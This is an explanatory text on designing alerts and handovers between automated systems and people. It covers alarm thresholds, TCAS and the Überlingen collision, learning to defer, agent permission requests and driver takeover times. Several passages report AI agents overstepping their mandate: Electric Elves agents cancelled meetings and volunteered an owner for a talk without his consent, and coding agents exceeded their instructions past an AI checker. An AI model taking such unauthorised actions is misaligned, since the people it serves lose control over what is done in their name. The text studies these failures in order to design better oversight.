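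Hospitals can reduce unnecessary alarms by adjusting the limits that trigger them. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) describes a US study that adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, and the study found no loss of patient safety.

A delay can remove even more alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of those, but it would also have postponed the alarm for every real emergency by 30 seconds. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns that reducing the number of alarms is not enough if important signals arrive late. Designers should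 therefore measure detection and delay as well as the number of alarms.

Some alarms concern the equipment itself. *From perception to response* (2026) reviews wearable monitors for ordinary hospital wards. One monitor alerted nurses only after a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes. It produced a median of 4.5 alerts per patient per day, but 878 of its 972 alerts were technical, and reviewers judged only 33 of the other 94 to be true. The long delay did not make most alerts useful, and a more reliable connection or sensor might have helped more.

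Another method starts from the number of alerts that staff can handle. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) compares prediction systems at the same "alarm budget", a fixed number of alarms per occupied bed per day, to see which flags the most observations before a cardiac arrest. It also calculates how many alerts staff must evaluate to find a true one, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. At a value of 1.9%, they would evaluate about 51 alerts, and at 15%, about seven. If each evaluation takes two minutes, finding each threat would take 102 minutes of work at 1.9% and 14 minutes at 15%.

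### Graded alarms

A single alarm sounds the same whether the system estimates a 2% or a 90% chance of a threat. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms", which indicate how probable the threat is. A system might show an amber caution for a possible threat, and a red warning with an audible alarm for a probable one.

Combining the low and high thresholds from the earlier table gives two levels of alert. Scores above the high threshold trigger a warning, and scores between the two thresholds trigger a caution.

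| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Caution | 18 | about 4,895 | 0.4% |
| Silence | 1 missed threat | | |

The detector has not improved, but nearly half the warnings are now true, compared with 1.9% of alerts from the single low-threshold alarm, so people have much more reason to respond to a warning at once. But only about one in 270 cautions is true, and if people learn to ignore them, they will miss 18 of every 100 threats. By the c/(c + m) rule, a caution is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than about 270 times the harm done by a needless one. A small light might meet that condition even if a loud tone would not.

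Experiments give mixed support for graded alarms. Sorkin and his colleagues found that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task without adding to their load. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots alerts about nearby aircraft and found no benefit from three levels of alert over two. They also found that misses harmed performance and that a system biased towards false alarms gave better results, which conflicts with the student experiment on gauges. The right balance between misses and false alarms evidently depends on the task, and designers should test graded alarms with the people who will use them.

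### Status and command displays

A general alarm alerts a person that something is wrong but leaves them to find the problem. A status display identifies the problem but leaves the person to choose a response, while a command display recommends one. Commands save the most time when they are right, but a person who follows a wrong command at once has no chance to notice the error.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the last two designs in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). They studied aircraft icing because the right response depends on where the ice is. Pilots normally lower the nose to recover when an iced wing stalls, but raise it when an iced tail stalls. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display.

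Status and command displays both helped pilots when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none. Performance suffered especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

That advice applies only if the person can turn a diagnosis into a response. Pilots in icing conditions can feel how the aircraft handles and compare that with the display. When people have no useful information of their own, or no time to use it, a status display leaves them with a decision they cannot make well. The collision-avoidance system on airliners uses commands for this reason.

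### How TCAS alerts pilots

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is aircraft equipment that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate their distance and altitude. It estimates how long until each one is closest by dividing its distance by its closing speed. For an aircraft 10 nautical miles away and closing at 900 knots, the estimate is 40 seconds.

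TCAS gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory announces "traffic, traffic" and shows the other aircraft on a display, so that the crew can look for it and prepare. This is a status alert. If the danger continues, a resolution advisory follows with a command such as "climb" or "descend". The time thresholds increase with altitude:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
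| Below 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Longer thresholds would give pilots more time but produce more unnecessary alerts, particularly near airports, where aircraft routinely fly close together. TCAS issues either advisory only if the aircraft are also close in altitude or about to be. It also uses a separate minimum distance, because some aircraft approach each other so slowly that the time calculation would never trigger an alert.

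To choose a command, TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft and compares the separation that a climb and a descent would achieve. The calculation allows the pilot five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". Neither crew can see this coordination out of the window, so a pilot who improvises may fly into the path of the other aircraft as it follows its own command.

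The wording of a command also affects whether people follow it correctly. An earlier version of TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots climbed or descended faster instead, which brought the aircraft closer together. The designers changed the announcement to "level off, level off", which names the action.

### The Überlingen collision

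On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had working TCAS equipment and both were at 36,000 feet as they approached each other. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

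| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The air traffic controller instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev, which is starting to descend, and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and the Tupolev crew acknowledge it |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
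| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. A co-pilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend when the resolution advisory came, and the controller's second instruction reinforced that choice. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

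The rules did not make clear which command had priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules let pilots use their own judgement in responding to a TCAS advisory. The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with the design of TCAS, because pilots have no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides.

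The controller did not know that TCAS had issued commands, because no automatic link sent them to his screen and he depended on the crew to report them by radio. He was also working alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know that the visual alert was off, and nothing on his screen indicated it, so the lack of a warning looked the same as it would have if the system were working and had detected no threat.

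TCAS could in principle have reversed its commands once the Tupolev descended. But the version in use allowed a reversal only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The designers had included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. The two aircraft descended too close together to satisfy the conditions. A later version of TCAS could detect this situation and reverse the commands.

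After the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller has said, unless doing so would be too dangerous. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office BAZL, explains that pilots must now do this. The investigators also wanted aircraft to send the advisories to controllers automatically. With a clear priority rule, pilots know which instruction to follow when the two conflict, as they did in the Tupolev cockpit, and controllers who could see the advisories would be less likely to contradict them.

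Pilots still often follow TCAS commands incorrectly, as *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found using radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a summary of this research by the pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA, reports that crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. FlightGlobal reports that correct responses to "climb" and "descend" commands never exceeded 30%, and that opposite responses reached 22%. The figures vary with the type of advisory and the scoring method, and the research could not directly determine how much safety suffered.

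Pilots themselves report fewer failures. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA, respondents said they had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The Tupolev crew had also reported the Boeing in sight almost a minute before the collision, but they could not tell by looking at it that its crew were about to receive a command to descend.

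## Deciding which decisions to pass to a person

Besides alerting a person to a threat, a system can pass them a decision it could have made itself, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether to cancel a meeting. Researchers call this deferral. The person may decide better than the system would, but answering takes their time and delays the action, and sometimes they don't answer at all. Designers therefore need a rule for which decisions are worth passing on.

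### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut used the wording of each message to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment, then created one, asked the user first, or did nothing.

Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't. The figures below are invented and run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

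| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected value of asking is 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p), and the other two rows are calculated the same way. At p = 50%, asking is worth 0.75, doing nothing 0.6 and acting 0.5, so the program should ask. With these values, it should do nothing when p is below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and act above 78%. If it could not ask, it should act above a single threshold of 56%, which comes from applying the c/(c + m) rule for alerts to actions.

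The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm to a user who is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. A user in a hurry loses more when the system does nothing, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before turning to their calendars, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

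LookOut had two further ways to limit the damage from a wrong guess. When it could not identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user choose the day. If it asked a question and got no answer, it withdrew after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. Withdrawing was safe because users could still open the calendar themselves, but many systems have no such harmless default.

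### The reject rule

LookOut was uncertain about what its user wanted. A system that reads X-rays knows what its users want but may be uncertain about the right answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a recognition system that is allowed to decline a case. Let an error cost 1 and a declined case cost c. If the system's best answer has probability q of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q. The system should therefore answer only when

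q > 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, for which the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines to answer in between. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for asking a person, c is 5/100, or 0.05, and the system should keep only the cases in which it is more than 95% sure.

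*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best balance of errors and declined cases only when the estimated probabilities are accurate. For cases where they are not, it proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a system that declined to classify the gastrointestinal images it was least certain about. When the images resembled its training images, it correctly classified all of the quarter it was most confident about. When the image resolution changed, its accuracy on the most confident quarter was 85%, compared with 68% on all images. Most of that gain came from recognising healthy tissue. The system still missed 39% of the abnormalities in the images it kept, and experts had to review the other three quarters.

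### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every declined case the same penalty, as if the person who receives the cases were equally good at all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a system that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the system should decide despite its uncertainty.

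Madras and colleagues proposed training the system to minimise the errors of the whole arrangement, which they called learning to defer. In plain notation, the system minimises the sum over all cases of

(1 − s) × M + s × (P + a)

Here s is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it decides itself. M is the loss from the machine's error on that case, P is the loss from the person's error, and a is the penalty for asking. If P is the same for every case, the formula reduces to Chow's problem. If P varies, the system has to estimate where the person will err as well as where it will err itself.

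The next table compares the two approaches for three invented kinds of skin complaint, with an error costing 100 and asking costing 5.

| | Machine right | Person right | Chow's rule | Cost if machine decides | Cost if person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 96% | 97% | Keep | 4 | 8 |
| Melanoma without pigment | 70% | 60% | Pass on | 30 | 45 |
| Unusual rash | 70% | 95% | Pass on | 30 | 10 |

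The machine is equally unsure about the melanoma and the rash, so Chow's rule treats them alike, whereas learning to defer passes on only the rash. The same reasoning applies to fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased system should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved that when all errors are equally bad and asking the person carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. It also gave a training method that leads to this rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

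A simple way to build such a system is to train the machine by itself, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and then compare the two on each case. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to fit all the cases. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the person is perfect on the larger one. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the person and learn the smaller one well.

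Learning to defer requires records of what people decided on cases whose right answers are known. Hospitals rarely have many such records for one doctor, so researchers often simulate the person or pool the decisions of several people. Madras and colleagues argued that people make similar enough mistakes for pooling to work, but their experiments used simulated decision-makers. A pooled record also cannot show that one radiologist is unusually good at fractures.

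### How deferral changes the person's work

The training formula treats the person's accuracy as fixed, but the choice of cases can affect it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using training images of which only about 3% showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed about 10% of all cases to a person, they passed on 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. Systems are less confident about conditions that were rare in their training data, so the person receives an unrepresentative mix of cases.

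The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images, passed on by a deferral method, as smooth or not smooth. Some people received an even mixture and others mostly one kind. Those with an uneven mixture were less accurate on the kind they saw most often, whichever it was. The most likely explanation is that people expected a more even mixture and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same answer many times, as students do in multiple-choice exams. If so, telling people what mixture to expect might help, though the experiment did not test this. The participants were not experts, and radiologists may respond differently. But a designer who measures a person's accuracy on ordinary cases cannot assume it will hold for deferred ones.

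### Medical trials

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A standard deferral system, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

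Sun and colleagues added a third option, in which the system passed the case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system passed 38% of the decisions to a radiologist. AI help improves radiologists' readings for some diseases and worsens them for others, and the third option let the system show the AI's opinion only where it was likely to be useful.

One version of the system reached 97.5% using only the name of the disease in question, without the image or the AI's output. On these data, a short table recording who was best at each disease might have worked as well as a complex model. The result needs confirmation on a larger scale, because the dataset was small and the researchers had to merge the radiologists' readings into a single artificial expert. They found the same ranking on two larger datasets, but had to simulate the readings in those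 with AI help.

A breast cancer screening trial of 31,301 women tested a simpler deferral rule in clinical use. AI identified low-risk scans, and no radiologist read them, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Radiologists read about a third of the scans, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026). The abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer, reports that their workload fell by 63.6% and that cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The callback rate for further tests rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed.

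At those rates, the AI arrangement would find about 31 more cancers among the 31,301 women. Deferral may not account for all of them, because the radiologists also had AI support for the scans they read. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how a health service weighs earlier diagnosis against the worry and cost of the extra tests.

A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women used AI more cautiously. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, so a person still saw every scan. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, reading work fell by 44%, and women in the AI group had 12% fewer breast cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. Those later diagnoses matter because they include cancers that screening missed. Deferral can therefore mean choosing how much human attention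 a case receives, including none.

### When the person does not answer

A radiologist eventually reads every scan in the queue, but a driver, a remote worker or the owner of a calendar may not respond in time. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 97%, and that an error counts as a loss of 100 and asking as a loss of 5. The average loss from errors is 10 per decision for the machine and 3 for the person, so the person's answer saves 7. Asking is worthwhile because 7 is more than 5.

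Now suppose the person answers only 60% of requests, and the machine makes the decision itself when they don't. Asking gains 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 on average, which is less than its cost of 5, so the machine should decide without asking. In general, asking is worthwhile only if

advantage of the person's decision > cost of asking ÷ probability of an answer

Here the right-hand side is 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3. Asking would be worthwhile only if the person answered more than 71% of requests.

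In the calculation, a request costs 5 even if nobody answers, which is reasonable when most of the cost comes from the interruption or the wait. If the cost arose only when someone replied, as with a fee per answer, asking would remain worthwhile at any response rate.

Electric Elves, a system of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California run its meetings in 2000, had trouble when people didn't respond to their agents. Each member had an agent that could tell others the member was late, postpone a meeting, order lunch or volunteer its owner to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that agents in the first version learned from examples when to ask their owners for a decision, but then waited indefinitely for an answer, even while other people sat in the meeting room.

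The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent would decide by itself, and this produced new failures. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its owner didn't reply. Another volunteered its owner for a talk he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The time limit ensured a decision whether or not the agent was fit to make it.

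Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which specify in advance what happens if the person doesn't answer. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask the person, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". HDHA means "ask, postpone the meeting if there is no answer, keep waiting, then let the agent decide".

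To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of four things:

- how good each party's decision is likely to be;
- how likely the person is to answer by each moment;
- how the cost of waiting grows;
- how much time a postponement buys, and what it costs.

The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's answer. Postponing the decision is most useful when the person is moderately likely to answer, because extra time makes little difference if they are already about to answer or are unlikely to answer at all.

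The researchers estimated that people took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. The table gives the value they calculated for each of four strategies; higher values are better.

| | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, owner in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
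| Small meeting, owner away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, owner away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and only their ranking is meaningful. Asking first is clearly best when the owner is in the office. When the owner is away and the meeting is large, asking first is no better than letting the agent decide at once. No single time limit suits all three situations.

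Ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the researchers introduced the new strategies, the agents did not repeat the serious mistakes of the first version. However, there was no comparison group, and people also adapted to the agents, with some arriving early so that their agent would not postpone the meeting. Users could also set fixed limits, such as forbidding their agent to move a meeting to lunchtime. Where conditions hardly varied, as in choosing a speaker for the weekly meeting, the researchers found that three lines of code implementing "ask, then decide" did about as well as the full planning method.

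### Overrides that may not happen

The same arithmetic applies when a person can take control without being asked. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, published a method called Flip-Team in August 2026. It covers handovers in systems that have a human on the loop. While the machine is in control, an override is worthwhile only if

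advantage of human control ≥ switching cost ÷ probability that the override happens

The advantage is the difference in expected future cost between leaving the machine in control and giving control to the person. The switching cost includes the mental effort of taking over. As in the example above, the model counts this cost even if the override doesn't happen, so a low probability of override raises the threshold.

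Relying on the person to override unprompted also stops being the best choice when the advantage of human control is large enough. The machine should then request a handover as well, because control then passes with certainty. If switching carries a penalty of h for the person and a for the machine, relying on an unprompted override makes sense only when the probability of an override is at least h/(h + a). Below that, the machine should either keep control or request a handover.

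The formulas rest on strong assumptions, namely that the person and machine want the same outcome, that all the costs are known, and that each controls the system by a fixed rule. The version with exact solutions also assumes that the system responds linearly to control. The probability is defined differently in two papers. In the August paper it is the likelihood that the person chooses to intervene, while in a companion paper, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* (2026), it is the likelihood that an attempted override succeeds. A designer would need to measure these separately, since a better alert might increase the first and a better switch the second.

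Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a set height.

| Method | Average cost | Share of time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0% |
| "Human" always in control | 43.2 | 100% |
| Switch when the height error is large | 55.3 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% below that of constant human control and 11% below that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which does not match its results. Switching control based only on the size of the error was the worst method, because it did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the person would not take over.

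The "human" in the test was a second control program that corrected errors more aggressively, and the researchers chose the probabilities of intervention by hand. The descent lasted three seconds and control changed hands 1.8 times on average, far too fast for a real operator to notice a problem and take over. Banik and Hovakimyan leave calibration against real operators to future work, so for now Flip-Team supports the form of the rule but does not provide the values a designer would need to apply it.

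### Robots that ask for help

All these rules depend on a reliable estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong, and language models' own confidence figures are often unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit, Bodrova and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that plan their actions with a language model. Its method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence figures into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

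Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The language model lists several possible actions, plus "none of these", and gives each a probability. The KnowNo method keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

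The designers set the threshold using practice cases with known right answers. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, they sort the scores from low to high and take the 341st, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.45 and the metal bowl 0.40, both remain and the robot asks a person.

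The method guarantees that the set will include the right option at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are. A poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix of situations as the practice cases, so it would not carry over from a tidy test kitchen to a cluttered home. It covers the choice of action but not its execution, so the robot may still drop the bowl. It also assumes that the person responds and gives the correct answer.

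The 85% is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose it asks in 60% of situations and the right option is always in the set when it does. All the failures, up to 15% of situations, could then occur in the 40% where the robot acts alone, making up to 37.5% of its unassisted actions wrong. Designers who care about unassisted errors should measure them directly.

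### Permission requests by software agents

Software agents that write code or manage email often ask permission before they run a command, delete a file or send a message. Mirsky and colleagues write that, besides acting or asking, an agent may wait, refuse or hand over the task, and that some of its actions may already be under way when the person replies. They argue that agents could use the planning methods of Scerri and colleagues to make these choices if the methods were extended to account for whether an action can be undone and what the agent is allowed to do.

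Most current agents use simpler rules, such as asking before every command of a certain type. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests, so most of these interruptions did not change what the agent did. The users were not necessarily careless, since most of the proposed actions may have been harmless.

A request for permission is worthwhile if

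d × k × L > a

where d is the probability that the action is harmful, k is the chance that the person notices, L is the loss they would prevent, and a is the cost of the interruption. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful, the loss is 100 and an interruption costs 0.3. A person who catches 90% of harmful actions saves 0.9 per request, three times what it costs. If they catch only 20%, they save 0.2 and the request is no longer worth making. Adding requests for harmless actions reduces their value in two ways. It lowers the average d, and it teaches people that requests are usually safe to approve, which lowers k. Uncritical approval thus resembles alarm fatigue, except that the person's habitual response lets the action go ahead.

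Experienced users often stop approving actions one by one. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This spares them many pointless requests, but they can stop only the errors they notice in time. The people who kept using the agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

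Designers can reduce requests by limiting what the agent can do. The agent can then act freely within those limits and ask only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. This approach works well for files that can be restored, but it does not help with an email the agent is authorised to send.

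Another method uses a second AI model to check each action and block those that seem dangerous. When Anthropic introduced such a checker in 2026, it missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Whether that is better than asking a person depends on how many of the same actions a person would catch after approving dozens of harmless ones, which an approval rate of 93% doesn't measure. A designer could measure this by inserting a few simulated harmful requests among the ordinary ones and counting how many of them users refuse.

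## Giving the person enough time to take over

A software agent can usually wait for its owner's permission before sending an email, but a car approaching road works keeps moving while the driver looks up from a book. Its designers therefore have to decide how early it should alert the driver. The time budget has to be long enough for the driver to take control and then act, for example by changing lane.

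### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading on a tablet when the takeover request sounds has to:

1. notice the signal;
2. look up at the road;
3. understand what is ahead and what is alongside and behind;
4. put down the tablet and take hold of the controls;
5. decide whether to brake or change lane;
6. steer or brake;
7. stabilise the car.

Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the reason for the request. Takeover time ends when the sixth step begins, with the first deliberate control action. Researchers commonly count an action as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Smaller movements may only steady the car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles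 and found that other researchers end the measurement when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so two published takeover times may measure different things.

A driver can act before becoming aware of the surrounding traffic. Someone who brakes within two seconds, for example, may not know that a lorry is close behind. Designers therefore need to know when drivers first act, whether they are aware of the traffic around them, and how well they drive afterwards. Mirror and shoulder checks give some indication of awareness. Common measures of driving quality include peak acceleration and the shortest time to collision, but these can conflict. Hard braking can increase the shortest time to collision with an obstacle ahead, but it also increases peak acceleration, throws the occupants forward and endangers the car behind.

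### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on time budgets. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the drivers the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash in the lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers were then 5 seconds from the crash, and the rest were 7 seconds away. A second group drove the same route manually.

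| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The table's takeover times for this experiment come from a review by Liang and colleagues. Drivers given two more seconds took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Three drivers with the shorter time budget stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. With either budget, only a minority of the drivers who changed lane looked over their shoulder first. The neighbouring lane was empty, but the drivers who didn't look could not have known that.

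Many later experiments adopted 7 seconds as a standard time budget, although this one gives little reason to think that is enough. Drivers with 7 seconds still braked or swerved about three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. The experiment also doesn't show precisely how much the extra two seconds helped. After exclusions, Gold and colleagues had 15 drivers in one group and 13 in the other, and the difference in peak acceleration between the groups was not statistically significant.

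Other studies have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues list nine that compared two or more budgets, and six of these recommended the longest budget tested. Such results show that more time helped within the range tested, but not how much would have been enough. One study that tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds found 10 seconds acceptable.

### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

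*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The 19.79 seconds came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They could have acted much sooner but had no reason to hurry. The same pattern appears at shorter budgets. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget. Drivers with the longer budget acted nearly two seconds later but still had about 4 seconds left, compared with 1.9 for drivers with the shorter budget.

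Takeover time depends on both how fast drivers can act and how soon they feel they need to. When they have time to spare, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking the wheel. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over than those under pressure, depending on what else they were doing.

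A designer cannot use takeover times measured under one time budget to justify a different budget. If drivers take 3 seconds on average when they have 7, some of that time is probably useful preparation. Cutting the budget to 4 seconds might make them act within 2 seconds, but they would know less about what was around them. A short takeover time may be a warning sign, since Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly and then braked or steered dangerously.

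A time budget could also be too long. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to reading. In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. The improvement has good support, but the decline is more speculative, and where it starts would depend on what counts as a good result. In one experiment, older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15 seconds. A designer who cares mainly about safety has more reason to worry about a budget that is too short.

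### Why the mean is the wrong target

A time budget based on the average driver is too short for many others. Takeover times are usually skewed, with most fairly close together and a few far longer. In one simulator experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common description of skewed data, the proportion of slower drivers would be as follows.

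| Time after the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 4.3 s (the mean) | 42% |
| 7.8 s | 5% |
| 10.3 s | 1% |
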